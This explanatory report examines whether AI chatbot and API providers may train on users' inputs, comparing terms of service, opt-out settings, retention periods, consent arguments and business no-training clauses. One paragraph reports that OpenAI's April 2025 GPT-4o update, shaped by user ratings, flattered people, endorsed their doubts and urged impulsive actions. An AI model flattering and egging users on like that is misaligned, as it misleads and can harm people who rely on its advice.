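# Whether AI Providers May Train on Customer Inputs: Terms of Service, De-identification and the Limits of Enforcement

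## What happens to a prompt after it is sent

Training on customer inputs means using what people send to an AI product to change the model it runs on. The best-known products are chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage one small piece at a time. Most of that text came from the public internet, and the supply is limited. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers admit to having scraped as much English text from the web as they can, and argues that the need for more gives them a reason to collect it from their customers. The Stanford study examined 28 policy documents from six large American developers and concluded that all six appear to train on consumers' chats by default.

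An input is anything a user sends to an AI product, including prompts, files, code, images and voice. Much of it is private, and some of it is commercially valuable. Whether a provider may train on an input depends first on what happens to it after it is sent, which few users see.

### From request to weights

Suppose a process engineer pastes two pages of notes into a chat assistant and asks for a diagnosis. The notes describe why batches of an adhesive keep failing and what the plant has already tried. A colleague's name and email address are at the bottom.

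The app sends the notes and the earlier messages in the conversation to the provider's servers, where software splits the text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the model as a large set of numbers, called weights, and the code that uses them. The model predicts which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. The weights do not change during this process, so the notes affect the answer only as part of the text the model is predicting from.

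The provider then usually stores the notes and the answer, both to let users return to the conversation later and to monitor for abuse. In its developer documentation, OpenAI calls data stored for the first purpose "application state". Abuse-monitoring logs can include prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories such as harmless and suspect. OpenAI keeps these logs for up to 30 days by default. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider stores nothing after answering the request.

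Providers disagree about how much policing needs storage. Some misuse shows only across several requests: a person might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) sets out the two positions. Anthropic requires 30 days of retention from business customers who want its most capable models. OpenAI has designed automated checks that send it a narrow safety signal while the customer keeps control of the stored prompts. This is an argument about security, and a company can take either side of it without training on a word. When a classifier does flag a consumer's chat, storage lasts much longer: up to two years for the text and up to seven for the classifier's scores, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

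A conversation is used for training only if the provider selects it. Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists four routes for consumer chats. The user may have left a model-improvement setting on, pressed a feedback button, or joined a testing programme. The fourth route is a safety system flagging the chat, in which case Anthropic may use it to train the models that its enforcement team relies on. According to a related help page, Anthropic takes the entire conversation, so pressing thumbs-down on one bad answer submits the whole exchange. Files in a connected service such as Google Drive are excluded unless the user copies their contents into the chat, as the engineer did.

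The provider then filters the conversation. Anthropic separates it from the user's ID and runs tools that remove or obscure sensitive data. King and colleagues found that Microsoft commits to removing names, phone numbers, email addresses and similar data. If the filter works on the engineer's notes, it removes the colleague's name but keeps the account of the adhesive, because that is the part useful for training.

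People also read some conversations. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, reviewers judge whether an answer was poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest a better one, and Google uses the suggestions to improve later answers. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before outside contractors see them. As a result, deleting a chat does not delete the reviewed copy, which Google keeps for up to three years. Disconnecting a chat from an account also does not remove identifying details from the text. King and colleagues cite reporters who interviewed contract workers reviewing chats for Meta. The workers routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one user from the transcripts.

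Only the last step changes the weights. Pre-training, a long stage, first teaches a model to predict text in general. Developers then adjust the model in two main ways. Fine-tuning gives the model a prompt with a good answer and shifts the weights slightly to make such an answer more probable. The reviewer's improved diagnosis could be one of these examples. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring system rates them, and the weights shift to make high-scoring answers more probable.

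The scores can come straight from users. In April 2025 OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from individual ChatGPT users to the scoring for a GPT-4o update that changed the model for everybody. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names user feedback as a likely contributor to this behavior, since people sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer.

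Cursor, a company that sells a coding assistant, runs the loop several times a day and can ship a new version about every five hours. According to *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, each cycle gathers billions of tokens from live sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights and tests the result. In a live comparison, the newer model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Users don't have to rate anything, because the system learns from whether they keep a suggestion or complain about it.

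### Why developers want conversations

A conversation records what a person wanted, the answer they received and how they reacted, whereas a web page shows finished text. The conversation therefore includes preferences, mistakes and corrections that the person had no reason to publish.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, turned such reactions into a training signal with no ratings at all. For every token in an answer, they computed how probable the model found it twice: once given the conversation so far, and once given the user's next message as well. The signal is the logarithm of the ratio:

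log [ P(token | conversation, user's next message) / P(token | conversation) ]

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to "is water wet?" The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user objects to the extra words. Those words are less probable once the objection is taken into account, so the ratio falls below one, its logarithm is negative, and training adjusts the weights to make them less likely. Training with this method on 14,000 real conversations improved an open model with eight billion weights on all five benchmarks, by between roughly one and three points. A smaller model gained eight points on a test of general helpfulness and lost about one on hard technical questions.

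*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tests how much information users' reactions carry by having models rewrite unsatisfactory answers from real conversations. A large model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the complaint and in 70% when it did not; for a small model the figures were 53% and 26%. The models revised single answers with their weights fixed, so the experiment does not show what training on the complaints would yield. The automatic scoring of the real conversations also agreed only weakly with a human check. More than half of the feedback failed a filter for lessons that would apply to other users, such as a complaint from someone who wanted a pasta recipe and only afterwards mentioned that it should be vegan.

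Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) are more doubtful. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, they found that using the content of users' feedback helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya and colleagues partly explain this by noting that the AI graders common in this research often fail to recognise the corrected answer as the better one. On balance, the public experiments indicate that noisy material gives a modest gain, and Cursor's figures suggest that a company with enough live traffic can get that gain repeatedly.

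None of these studies isolates the kind of input the engineer supplied, an expert's record of what failed and why. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* lists coding, analysis and reasoning as the skills that users' chats will help improve, and experts' sessions are an obvious source of training data for those skills. Experts also have the most to lose if their sessions are used for training, a concern raised in a 2026 dispute over mathematicians' sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Cursor is already exploring versions of its model for particular organisations, trained on how their own people work.

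### Reading, remembering, storing and training

Users often say that a chatbot "learned" something they told it. This can describe four events, but only one of them, a change in the model's weights, is training.

| | Where the engineer's notes are | Whose answers they can affect | What removes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | In the text the model reads for this conversation | The engineer's, in this conversation | Starting a new conversation |
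| Memory | In a store tied to the engineer's account | The engineer's, in later conversations | Deleting the memory and its sources |
| Logs | In the provider's storage | Nobody's, unless the provider reuses them | Deletion or expiry |
| Weights | Spread across the numbers that make up the model | Every user's | No routine method |

Memory works by looking up a saved detail and placing it in a new conversation's context. It causes the most confusion because an assistant that mentions the adhesive a month later seems to have changed. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, so deleting the original chat may leave the memory in place. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also train on remembered information if the user has left the model-improvement setting on.

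The settings for storage and training are also separate. If a Gemini user turns off the activity setting, Google does not train on new chats unless the user sends feedback, but it still stores them for 72 hours. Providers can use stored text without changing a model's weights. OpenAI tells API customers who choose to share their data that it will use the data to find usage patterns, measure quality and inform training. A promise to use data only to "improve the service" could cover any of these uses.

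Training is hard to reverse because the weights contain no separate entry for the engineer's notes. Each example changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and millions of other examples change the same weights. Deleting the source text afterwards leaves the weights as they are. Anthropic says that when a user switches training off or deletes a chat, the data is kept out of future training but stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained. OpenAI undid its GPT-4o update by restoring the whole previous version, which discarded the update's improvements along with its flattery. Restoring an earlier version cannot remove only one person's contribution. The reliable remedy is to train again without the text, starting from a version that never saw it.

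In its model training notice, Anthropic reserves the right to reuse training material for newer models, and it may keep de-identified consumer chats in its training pipelines for up to five years.

### Whose account, whose instructions

The engineer could have reached the same model in three ways. An individual can open a consumer chat account, free or paid. A business workspace is a similar product that an employer buys and administers for its staff. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's own software send requests directly to the model. King and colleagues found that providers typically exclude business customers' data from training unless the customer opts in, but use consumers' chats unless the individual opts out, where that is possible. The default for the engineer's two pages can therefore depend on which login they used.

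Under Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a controller decides why and how to use personal data (information about an identified or identifiable living person), and a processor handles the data on the controller's instructions. The provider is normally the controller for consumer accounts and the processor for business accounts. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum* commits OpenAI to handling the customer's data only on documented instructions and makes the customer responsible for having the right to supply it. A processor that trained a general model for its own benefit would be deciding for itself why to use the data, which is the controller's role.

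However, the addendum defines "Customer Data" as personal data, which includes the colleague's name and email address but not the reasons the adhesive fails. For those, the employer has to rely on the rest of its contract.

### Three readings of "may"

If the engineer used a consumer account and left the training setting on, the terms probably permit the provider to train on the notes. But the colleague never accepted those terms, and the employer, who owns the method, may not know that anyone pasted it anywhere. A contract between the engineer and the provider therefore cannot settle whether the law permits the training. A practice can also satisfy both contract and law and still lack a good justification, for instance if most people would have refused had anyone asked them plainly, or if an expert's competitors get the benefit.

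The answers can also differ within a single input. Removing the colleague's name may settle the complaint about personal data, but it does not address the employer's loss, if there is one. That loss lies in know-how, meaning the methods, judgements and experience that gave the plant its advantage, none of which carry anyone's name. For each input and kind of access, the question is therefore whether the contract, the law and good reasons each allow the provider to use the input to change its model's weights, and whether the answer is the same for the people the input describes as for the expertise it contains.

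## What consumer terms permit

When the adhesive engineer opened a personal chat account, they accepted a standard contract that users cannot negotiate and the provider can revise. Whether the provider may train on the notes depends first on that contract and then on whether the engineer changed one setting.

Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), the user keeps ownership of the input and owns the output. OpenAI may use both to provide, maintain, develop and improve its services. The word "train" appears only in the next clause, which explains how to opt out, so a reader has to infer that "improve" includes training. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* list the same uses and add the word "worldwide". OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026) states explicitly that the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT, and that an opt-out covers only new conversations.

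Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) allow the company to use inputs and outputs to improve its services and develop other products, including by training its models, unless the user opts out. Even after an opt-out, Anthropic will train on a conversation if the user gives feedback on it or if a safety system flags it.

Keeping ownership does little to limit any of this, because owners can give others permission to use what they own. Both ownership clauses also apply only between the user and the provider, so they do not settle whether the notes belonged to the engineer or to the plant. Both contracts cap the provider's liability, as far as the law allows, at $100 or the fees the user recently paid, whichever is greater, so the cap for someone on a free account is $100.

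### Seven chatbots compared

King and colleagues wanted to know whether an ordinary customer could find out what happens to a chat. They studied the six American companies that run consumer chatbots and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. For each company, they gathered the main privacy policy and the narrower policies it linked to, then opened a new account and collected the documents that the sign-up screens and settings pointed to. They sorted the provisions by hand into categories, and a second team member checked each person's work. Most of the categories came from the California Consumer Privacy Act, which gives residents rights to see, correct and delete data about them. The team added others for practices that older privacy law does not describe, such as training on chats. The policies date from May 2025, though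 the study accounts for Anthropic's later change.

The main finding, that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default, rests on uneven evidence. Amazon's privacy policy does not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot saying that the company may review and retain interactions to improve its AI models. They also treat a company that says it "may" train on chats as one that does, unless it rules training out. This is a fair reading of what the customer has permitted, but weaker evidence of what the company does.

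The study has stronger evidence that the answer is hard to find. OpenAI's practices were spread over six documents, and in nearly every case the narrower policies disclosed uses that the main policy left out. Some of those uses go beyond chats. Microsoft trains on data from Bing and from people's interactions with its ads, and Meta trains on posts, photos and captions, though not on private messages. Four of the six companies appear to train on chats from children aged 13 and over, though Google does so only if the child opts in. Microsoft does not train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and Anthropic does not accept users under 18.

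*You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared five chatbots in February 2026. Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, read the settings screens as well as the policies and asked what a user loses by refusing. What follows draws on both studies and the providers' own pages.

| Chatbot | Source and date | Training by default | Opting out, and its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
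| ChatGPT | OpenAI, March 2026 | Yes | A setting or a web form; covers new conversations only |
| Claude | Anthropic, October 2025 | Yes | A setting; rated and safety-flagged conversations stay available for training |
| Gemini | Christakis, February 2026 | Yes, while the activity setting is on | Turning activity off, which also stops Google saving chats; feedback still counts |
| Grok | Christakis, February 2026 | Yes | Separate settings on X and on Grok's own site; rated conversations still count |
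| DeepSeek | Christakis, February 2026 | Permitted; default unclear | A right to opt out, with no clear path to it |
| Copilot | King and colleagues, May 2025 | Yes | A setting; Microsoft excludes the contents of uploaded files in any case |
| Meta AI | King and colleagues, May 2025 | Yes | No clear route |

Providers differ more in what users lose by refusing training than in their default settings. OpenAI and Anthropic let users refuse training and keep their chat history. Google controls both with one setting, so Gemini users who want to keep their history must also allow training. Christakis calls this a structural dilemma for anyone who uses a chatbot as a working space. The combined setting may explain why King and colleagues say in their text that Google has no clear opt-out but list one in their table.

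xAI's Grok also runs inside the social network X. Since January 2026, X's terms have counted prompts and outputs as user content and given X a licence to use them "for any purpose", including training. X's settings still offer an opt-out, but Christakis argues that the breadth of the licence undercuts it. At the least, a help page supports users who rely on the opt-out, but the contract grants X much broader rights.

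#### Ratings and safety flags

If a user who has opted out of training rates one answer thumbs-down, some providers may still train on the whole conversation. Christakis names OpenAI and xAI as providers that reserve this right, and reports that xAI mentions it on a help page but not beside the opt-out setting. Christakis's list omits Anthropic, whose terms contain the same exception, and Google, which also uses chats that people submit as feedback. OpenAI's page, as updated in March 2026, no longer includes the sentence Christakis quotes. However, OpenAI's terms still allow it to use feedback without restriction and do not specify whether feedback includes the conversation around a rating.

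Users cannot avoid the safety exception by being careful about which buttons they press. The exception exists for a good reason. If people who misuse a chatbot could keep their chats out of classifier training by changing a setting, the training data would lack the most useful examples. But classifiers also flag innocent conversations, as Anthropic implies when it argues that more data will make such mistakes rarer, and users who had opted out of training then lose that opt-out for the flagged conversations. Anthropic's 2024 terms allowed it to train models for its trust and safety team on flagged material. The current terms also cover training to "advance our safety research", which could include other models. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* still describes the narrower use, so a user who checked only that help page would underestimate what the contract allows.

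#### Storage and human readers

King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI keep at least some consumer chats indefinitely. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user chooses 3 or 36 months. All five providers in Christakis's comparison reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google warns users about this in the chat window, where it advises them not to enter anything confidential.

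### Anthropic's change of 2025

Anthropic had been the exception among the large American providers. In its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2024), it promised not to train its models on users' material unless the material was publicly available, the user had given feedback on it, or a safety review had flagged it. At the end of August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would start training on consumer chats and coding sessions. The change covered the free plan and both paid consumer plans, but not business accounts or the API.

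Anthropic presented the change to existing users in a pop-up window that asked them to accept new terms and included a switch, on by default, that let Anthropic use their chats to improve Claude. Anthropic first set the deadline at 28 September but, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026), later moved it to 8 October. After that date, users had to make a selection to keep using Claude. New users make the choice when they sign up.

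The same switch set how long Anthropic keeps the data. Users who turned it off stayed on the existing 30-day period, while those who left it on moved to five years. heise online's *Opt-out required* (2025) reports the company's reasoning that models take 18 to 24 months to develop, and that data that stays consistent over a longer time should make their behavior steadier. Five years covers at least two such cycles, so the justification has to depend mostly on the claim about consistency. No setting allows training without five-year storage. Users who want that combination can only delete individual conversations, which removes those conversations from the longer period. The change did shorten storage of feedback, from ten years to five, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store personal data*.

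The new terms applied only to new chats and to old ones that the user resumed. Asking one more question in a year-old chat brought it under the new setting, even though it had been written under the earlier promise. Anthropic's opt-out is also wider than OpenAI's. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching the setting off keeps both new and previously stored chats out of future training.

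Anthropic's announcement presented the change as giving users the choice to allow training. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025), written for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks changes to online terms, described it as a move from opt-in to opt-out. The contract supports Wheeler's description, since the permission holds "unless you opt out". Anthropic's wording is accurate for anyone who read the window and decided, but not for a person who pressed the accept button to get back to work.

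Anthropic revised its consumer privacy policy again in January and July 2026. The revisions covered topics such as health apps, connected services and identity checks, but did not change the training setting.

The episode also shows that a promise to consumers lasts only until the provider changes its terms. Under both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms, a person who keeps using the service after a change has agreed to it. OpenAI commits to 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users. Anthropic gave more than 30 days in 2025, but its terms set no minimum.

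### The argument from consent

Providers have a serious case for training by default. Everyone who uses a model benefits from what it gains from real conversations, including people who refuse to contribute. Microsoft, in a passage that King and colleagues quote, adds that a wider range of conversations helps Copilot understand regional languages and cultural references. A pool made up only of volunteers would be smaller and would overrepresent people who look through settings menus. Better safety classifiers also protect people who never use a chatbot. The burden on an individual who objects is small, at least with OpenAI and Anthropic, where users can turn off one setting and keep their chat history, or use a temporary chat for a sensitive subject.

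The case for letting providers train on customer inputs depends on consent. If the provider told the user about training, the user could have refused but did not, and the user had the right to share the material, it is hard to see whom the provider has wronged. This is consent in the everyday sense. European law sets a stricter test, and the companies in the Stanford study that cite that law rely on a different legal ground.

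#### Did the provider tell the user?

Users have consented to training in the contractual sense, since each accepted terms that permit it or link to a page that explains it. Few people read such terms, and those who do find the word "improve", which Christakis breaks down into training future models, adjusting existing ones, building safety classifiers and ordinary product analysis. A person could reasonably accept product analysis but object to training future models. Christakis cites a British study in which 76% of participants lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks of using chatbots, and concedes that no large representative survey has measured what users think happens to their conversations.

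*Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, reports a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users and provides the best evidence so far on what users would accept. Most of them (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher share than for the content of emails. Asked whether their chats would stay private, they averaged 40 on a scale where 50 is neutral. Many suspect that someone will use what they write, but they write it anyway, and nearly half had discussed their health with ChatGPT.

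The researchers then asked each person to rate the appropriateness of 30 short scenarios in which an organisation received their ChatGPT conversations. They varied seven details at random, including who received the data, what for, and whether the user knew. The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference, and people rated sharing for "training future AI models" about as appropriate as sharing for medical or charitable-sounding ends. Collecting the data without telling people lowered the average rating by about four points compared with asking permission in advance. Leaving in personal identifiers lowered it by two.

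Tran and colleagues conclude that asking in advance matters most to users, but in their estimates, telling people about the collection without asking them scored only 0.4 points below asking, a gap the study cannot distinguish from zero. That helps providers, which mostly tell users without asking. But even in the baseline scenario, where a hospital asked for consent in advance and received anonymised conversations with identifiers removed, the estimated rating was about 41, on the "inappropriate" side of neutral. The differences between scenarios are small compared with this general reluctance.

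Participants in the study judged imagined transfers to outside organisations, which may bother them more than a provider training on chats it already holds. The sample also had a larger share of men, Democrats and graduates than the country does. The result therefore doesn't measure support for any company's training policy, but it does make it implausible that silence from millions of users means approval.

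#### Could the user refuse?

Consumers can usually refuse to let a provider train on their chats, and in ChatGPT and Claude this takes under a minute. But people tend to leave defaults alone, particularly when the effect is invisible, as King and colleagues point out. A chatbot behaves the same from day to day whether or not its provider trains on the chats. When training is on by default, the provider therefore cannot distinguish users who agree to it from those who never noticed the setting or meant to look into it later.

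Anthropic's window is the hardest case for this objection because it required every existing user to choose. The answers would be good evidence of consent if the switch had had no starting position, but it was already on, so the quickest way through the window was also the answer Anthropic wanted. The label matters too. OpenAI calls its setting "Improve the model for everyone", which King and colleagues describe as an appeal to guilt. That may be harsh, since the statement is true, but the label mentions only the benefit of leaving the setting on.

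An opt-out also can't undo past training. A Claude user who discovers the setting after a year of health questions can keep them out of future training, but not out of a model that has already learned from them. A ChatGPT user gets less, because OpenAI promises to exclude only new conversations. People can consent to something irreversible, such as donating blood, but we expect the nurse to make sure beforehand that the donor understands. By that standard, a default that people discover late is a poor way to get permission for something they can't take back, especially for those who discover it last.

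The argument from consent therefore succeeds for people who write about their own affairs, saw the choice and left training on. It is weaker for the many who never noticed the choice, and it fails for Meta AI users to the extent that they have no clear way to refuse.

### When the material belongs to somebody else

Suppose a consultant pastes a client's supply contract into a personal chatbot account to get a quick summary. This is ordinary, since 53% of the people Tran and colleagues surveyed used ChatGPT for help with their jobs. The consultant may have read every policy and deliberately left the training setting on, but the consent needed is the client's.

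The contracts deal with this through a warranty, a promise by the user that a fact is true. OpenAI's users promise that they have all the rights and permissions needed to provide their input. Anthropic's users promise that they have whatever rights Anthropic needs to process the input under its terms, which by default includes training. The consultant almost certainly lacks that right, because the client handed over the contract for a particular job and probably under a duty of confidence. The promise does not create the right, but it determines who pays if the right is missing. Anthropic's terms require an individual who breaks the promise to cover the company's resulting losses, while OpenAI's terms require this only of businesses and organisations.

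Neither arrangement protects the client, who has no account, never saw the terms and cannot opt out. If the consultant registered with a work email address, the employer may be able to take over the account and see its contents, after notice. If the consultant used a private address, the employer may never find out.

Providers have a good defence for storing and summarising the contract. They can argue that no online service checks who owns each document its users upload, and that the consultant is the one who broke a duty. A provider that could not rely on its users' word could hardly operate. Training is harder to defend this way, because it is an additional use that benefits the provider and that the summary does not require. The provider may not know about this contract, but it knows that people paste in material that isn't theirs, which is presumably one reason Google advises against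 entering confidential information. Christakis cites the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, for the view that such warnings are an incomplete response and risk shifting responsibility onto users.

The same problem arises more often in personal life than in business. People ask chatbots about a partner's diagnosis, a friend's drinking or a manager's emails. A voice conversation can pick up other people in the room, and Google tells Gemini users to ask permission before recording others. Anthropic's separate privacy policy for non-users describes rights they may have over their data. They can use those rights only if they learn that a conversation about them exists, and usually only the person who typed it could tell them.

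The proposed reforms would mostly improve the terms for users. King and colleagues want the law to require an opt-in for training, and Christakis wants opt-outs that a rating cannot override and storage periods that do not depend on the training choice. Either would make the consultant's own consent more meaningful, but neither would require the client's consent. King and colleagues also propose that providers filter personal data out of chats by default, which would help the friend and the partner to some extent. In the supply contract, the filter would remove the names but leave the prices.

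## What business and API terms promise and what they leave open

If the consultant who pasted a client's supply contract into a personal account had used an employer's account instead, the document and the model would have been the same, but different terms would have applied. Under business terms, the provider does not train on the customer's material unless the customer agrees, whereas consumer terms start from the opposite default.

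### The no-training clause

OpenAI's Services Agreement, which dates from May 2025, covers both company workspaces and the API. In section 4.2, OpenAI promises to use customer content (inputs and outputs) only as necessary to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It also promises that it "will not use Customer Content to develop or improve the Services" unless the customer "explicitly agrees". ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training*, a record from a service that archives companies' terms, shows the same wording in July 2026. OpenAI's earlier *Business terms* (2023) made the same promise about developing and improving the services, but with no exception for customers who agree.

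The clause gives the adhesive engineer's employer more protection than the data processing addendum, which covers only personal data. Customer content includes the account of why the batches fail, whether or not it names anybody. Customer content is also confidential information, which OpenAI may use only to exercise its rights and meet its obligations under the agreement.

Other large providers made similar promises in 2025, in different words. Anthropic's commercial terms barred it from training models on customer content. Microsoft promised not to train foundation models on its Azure customers' prompts without their permission. Amazon made a similar commitment for Bedrock, its service for reaching models from several developers. Google did not use prompts from paying customers of its Gemini API to improve its products, but outside Europe it could use prompts from unpaid use to develop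 its products and machine learning, and human reviewers could read them.

How long such a promise lasts depends on how the customer bought the service. Changes to OpenAI's agreement generally do not apply to order forms that customers have already signed, except for legally required updates and newly launched services. Customers who ordered through an online order page have less protection. OpenAI gives them 30 days' notice of changes it considers material, and continued use counts as acceptance, much as it does for consumers.

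The agreement also caps OpenAI's total liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, unless OpenAI acted with gross negligence or wilful misconduct. If OpenAI broke its promise, a small manufacturer could lose a method worth millions and recover only a few thousand dollars.

### "Train" and "improve"

A promise not to use customer content to improve the service covers more than a promise not to train on it. A provider that has promised only not to train could still run customers' prompts through a new model to see whether it answers better than the old one, or have product designers study them, because neither changes the model's weights. OpenAI's contractual wording rules out both, since each would use customer content to improve the services. Its public pages are narrower: *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* promises not to use business data for "training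 or improving our models" by default, and OpenAI (2026) says only that it does not train its models on business data by default. A customer who wants the broader promise should rely on the contract.

OpenAI's terms are less clear about training safety classifiers. OpenAI may use customer content as necessary to "prevent abuse", and a classifier trained on real misuse would presumably catch more of it. But the agreement defines the services to include associated software and tools, and a classifier that screens customers' requests seems to be one of these. If so, training it on customer content would count as improving the services, which OpenAI may do only if the customer agrees.

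A nearby clause bars customers from using OpenAI's outputs to build competing AI models but allows them to build classifiers for internal use, so the drafters knew how to distinguish the two kinds of model. The promise about customer content makes no such distinction. The stricter reading, that the promise covers both kinds, therefore seems better, though a dispute about it would go to a private arbitrator and might never be resolved publicly.

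The clause does not stop a customer from training a model on its own data. Businesses can pay OpenAI to fine-tune a model on their examples, and ConductAtlas records OpenAI's commitment to reserve such models for that customer and never use them to train other models. If the adhesive maker did this, its notes would change the weights of only its own version.

### Permission and feedback

API customers can opt in to sharing data through a dashboard setting. The contract requires the customer to agree explicitly but does not specify which employees can agree on the organisation's behalf. An engineer with control of the account might turn on sharing for a test project and leave it on when the project starts handling real orders.

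People whose text is sent through an API account may not know about the customer's choice to share data. If a clinic's booking app runs on the API, the clinic is OpenAI's customer and the patients are "end users". The clinic must obtain the consents needed for OpenAI to deliver the service, and it warrants that it has the rights to everything it sends. If the clinic chose to share data, its patients' messages would become available for training, although the patients have no contract with OpenAI and no setting to change.

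A separate clause lets OpenAI "use and exploit Feedback without restriction or compensation", and ConductAtlas found the same grant in the 2026 terms. The agreement defines feedback as any feedback the customer gives OpenAI about the services. A suggestion for a new menu clearly qualifies. It is less clear whether the clause also covers the conversation when an employee marks an answer as poor, since the rating makes little sense without it. The conversation is still customer content, so OpenAI's promise not to use that content to improve its services should protect it. However, the definition does not exclude attached material, and a careful customer would ask for that exclusion in writing.

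### Data about the data

Every provider also records how many messages a company sent, when, to which model and at what cost. OpenAI calls this kind of information system data, which it defines in its API documentation as account data, metadata and usage data that contain no customer content. Its examples include analytics, billing information, support requests and "structured output schema". If a customer pays to have its content stored in a chosen region, that guarantee does not cover system data.

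Most of these items reveal little, but a structured output schema can reveal a good deal. This is a template the developer supplies so that the model's answers arrive in a fixed form. If the adhesive plant's template has fields for humidity at mixing, time between coats and the supplier of the primer, it shows which variables the plant has learned to watch. Under the agreement, the template would seem to be customer content too, because an input is anything the customer sends to the services. The documentation does not treat it as customer content, however, and customers have to notice this discrepancy themselves.

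Metadata can also come from the content itself. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI reserves the right to run any business data through classifiers and safety tools, "including to better understand how our services are used", and describes the resulting labels as metadata that does not contain the underlying business data. A label such as "legal and regulatory work" does not disclose the consultant's prices, but months of such labels would show that a company's lawyers had suddenly become busy, perhaps because of a merger or a lawsuit.

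### The claim about de-identified data

Tom Chavez (2026), who runs a company that sells privacy and consent software, argues in *Big AI doesn’t care about your data anymore*, a commentary for Fortune, that this kind of knowledge is now more valuable to AI developers than text. He accepts that OpenAI's models don't learn from business use but says that the company does, and that its contract lets it use "de-identified, aggregated versions of your data to improve and add features".

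The business contract does not support that last claim. Neither the Services Agreement nor OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which override the agreement where the two conflict, makes an exception for de-identified or aggregated content. In the data processing addendum, OpenAI (2025) accepts duties for de-identified data, including not trying to re-identify anyone, that apply "to the extent that Customer permits or instructs" it to process data in that form. These duties limit what OpenAI may do once the customer has given permission, but do not themselves give permission.

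Chavez cites no clause, and he may have had another document in mind. His claim may come from a privacy policy provision, tracked by ConductAtlas, about de-identified personal data that can be kept after an account is deleted. But a privacy policy for individuals would not override the promise to businesses. Contracts of the kind Chavez describes exist, mostly among software vendors that build on other companies' models.

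#### Seventeen million messages

Chavez's better evidence is a study that OpenAI published. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) examines how companies use ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workspace for large organisations. OpenAI employs three of the five researchers and paid the other two as contractors. The main sample covers 1,764 organisations and 17,446,551 messages, measured six months after each organisation adopted the product.

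The team took job titles from the organisations' administrative records and grouped them by function and seniority. An automated classifier then assigned messages to types of work, such as writing, data analysis or finance. This step covered a smaller sample of 973 organisations and about 8.7 million messages, because the classifier's data began only in October 2025. For a separate sample of American public companies, the researchers linked each company's total usage, not its individual messages, to its published accounts. Chavez combines these three samples when describing 17 million messages sorted by task and matched to financial results.

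According to the paper, the researchers used de-identified data, classified messages with automated systems, read no individual customer's messages by hand, and reported only totals and averages. These are reasonable safeguards against exposing a person or company to the paper's readers. They do less to limit what OpenAI learns, since it holds the account records used to build the study.

A sales team could use these results. Output for enterprise customers grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and roughly half of that growth came from companies that already had the product. Marketing staff sent more messages than executives, and early-career workers sent many more than senior ones. The study used only a random sample of the public companies, to limit disclosure of commercially sensitive information about OpenAI's business.

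The study involved no training, but it may still conflict with section 4.2. Sorting messages by type of work is a use of customer content, and the section does not list economic research as a permitted purpose. OpenAI could answer that the classifier runs as part of the service and that the researchers handled only its labels, which are metadata. It also discloses this kind of analysis on its enterprise privacy page. The 2023 terms committed OpenAI to handling content in line with that page, but the 2025 agreement does not list the page among the policies it incorporates. A customer would have an argument against the study but would struggle to show any loss.

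OpenAI takes a broad view of how it may use customer content through automation. In another report on ChatGPT at work, it states that it "did not review any user or customer content" and, in the next sentence, that automated content classifiers did all the analysis of usage trends. Both statements can be true only if machine reading does not count as review. Most customers would probably accept that distinction for spam filtering but be less sure about it for market research.

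It can also be hard to separate understanding a service from improving it. According to OpenAI, Enterprise customers can request a benchmark that compares their organisation with leading users. The benchmark needs no customer content if it counts only messages and active users, but if it draws on the classified messages, OpenAI has used some customers' content to develop a feature for others.

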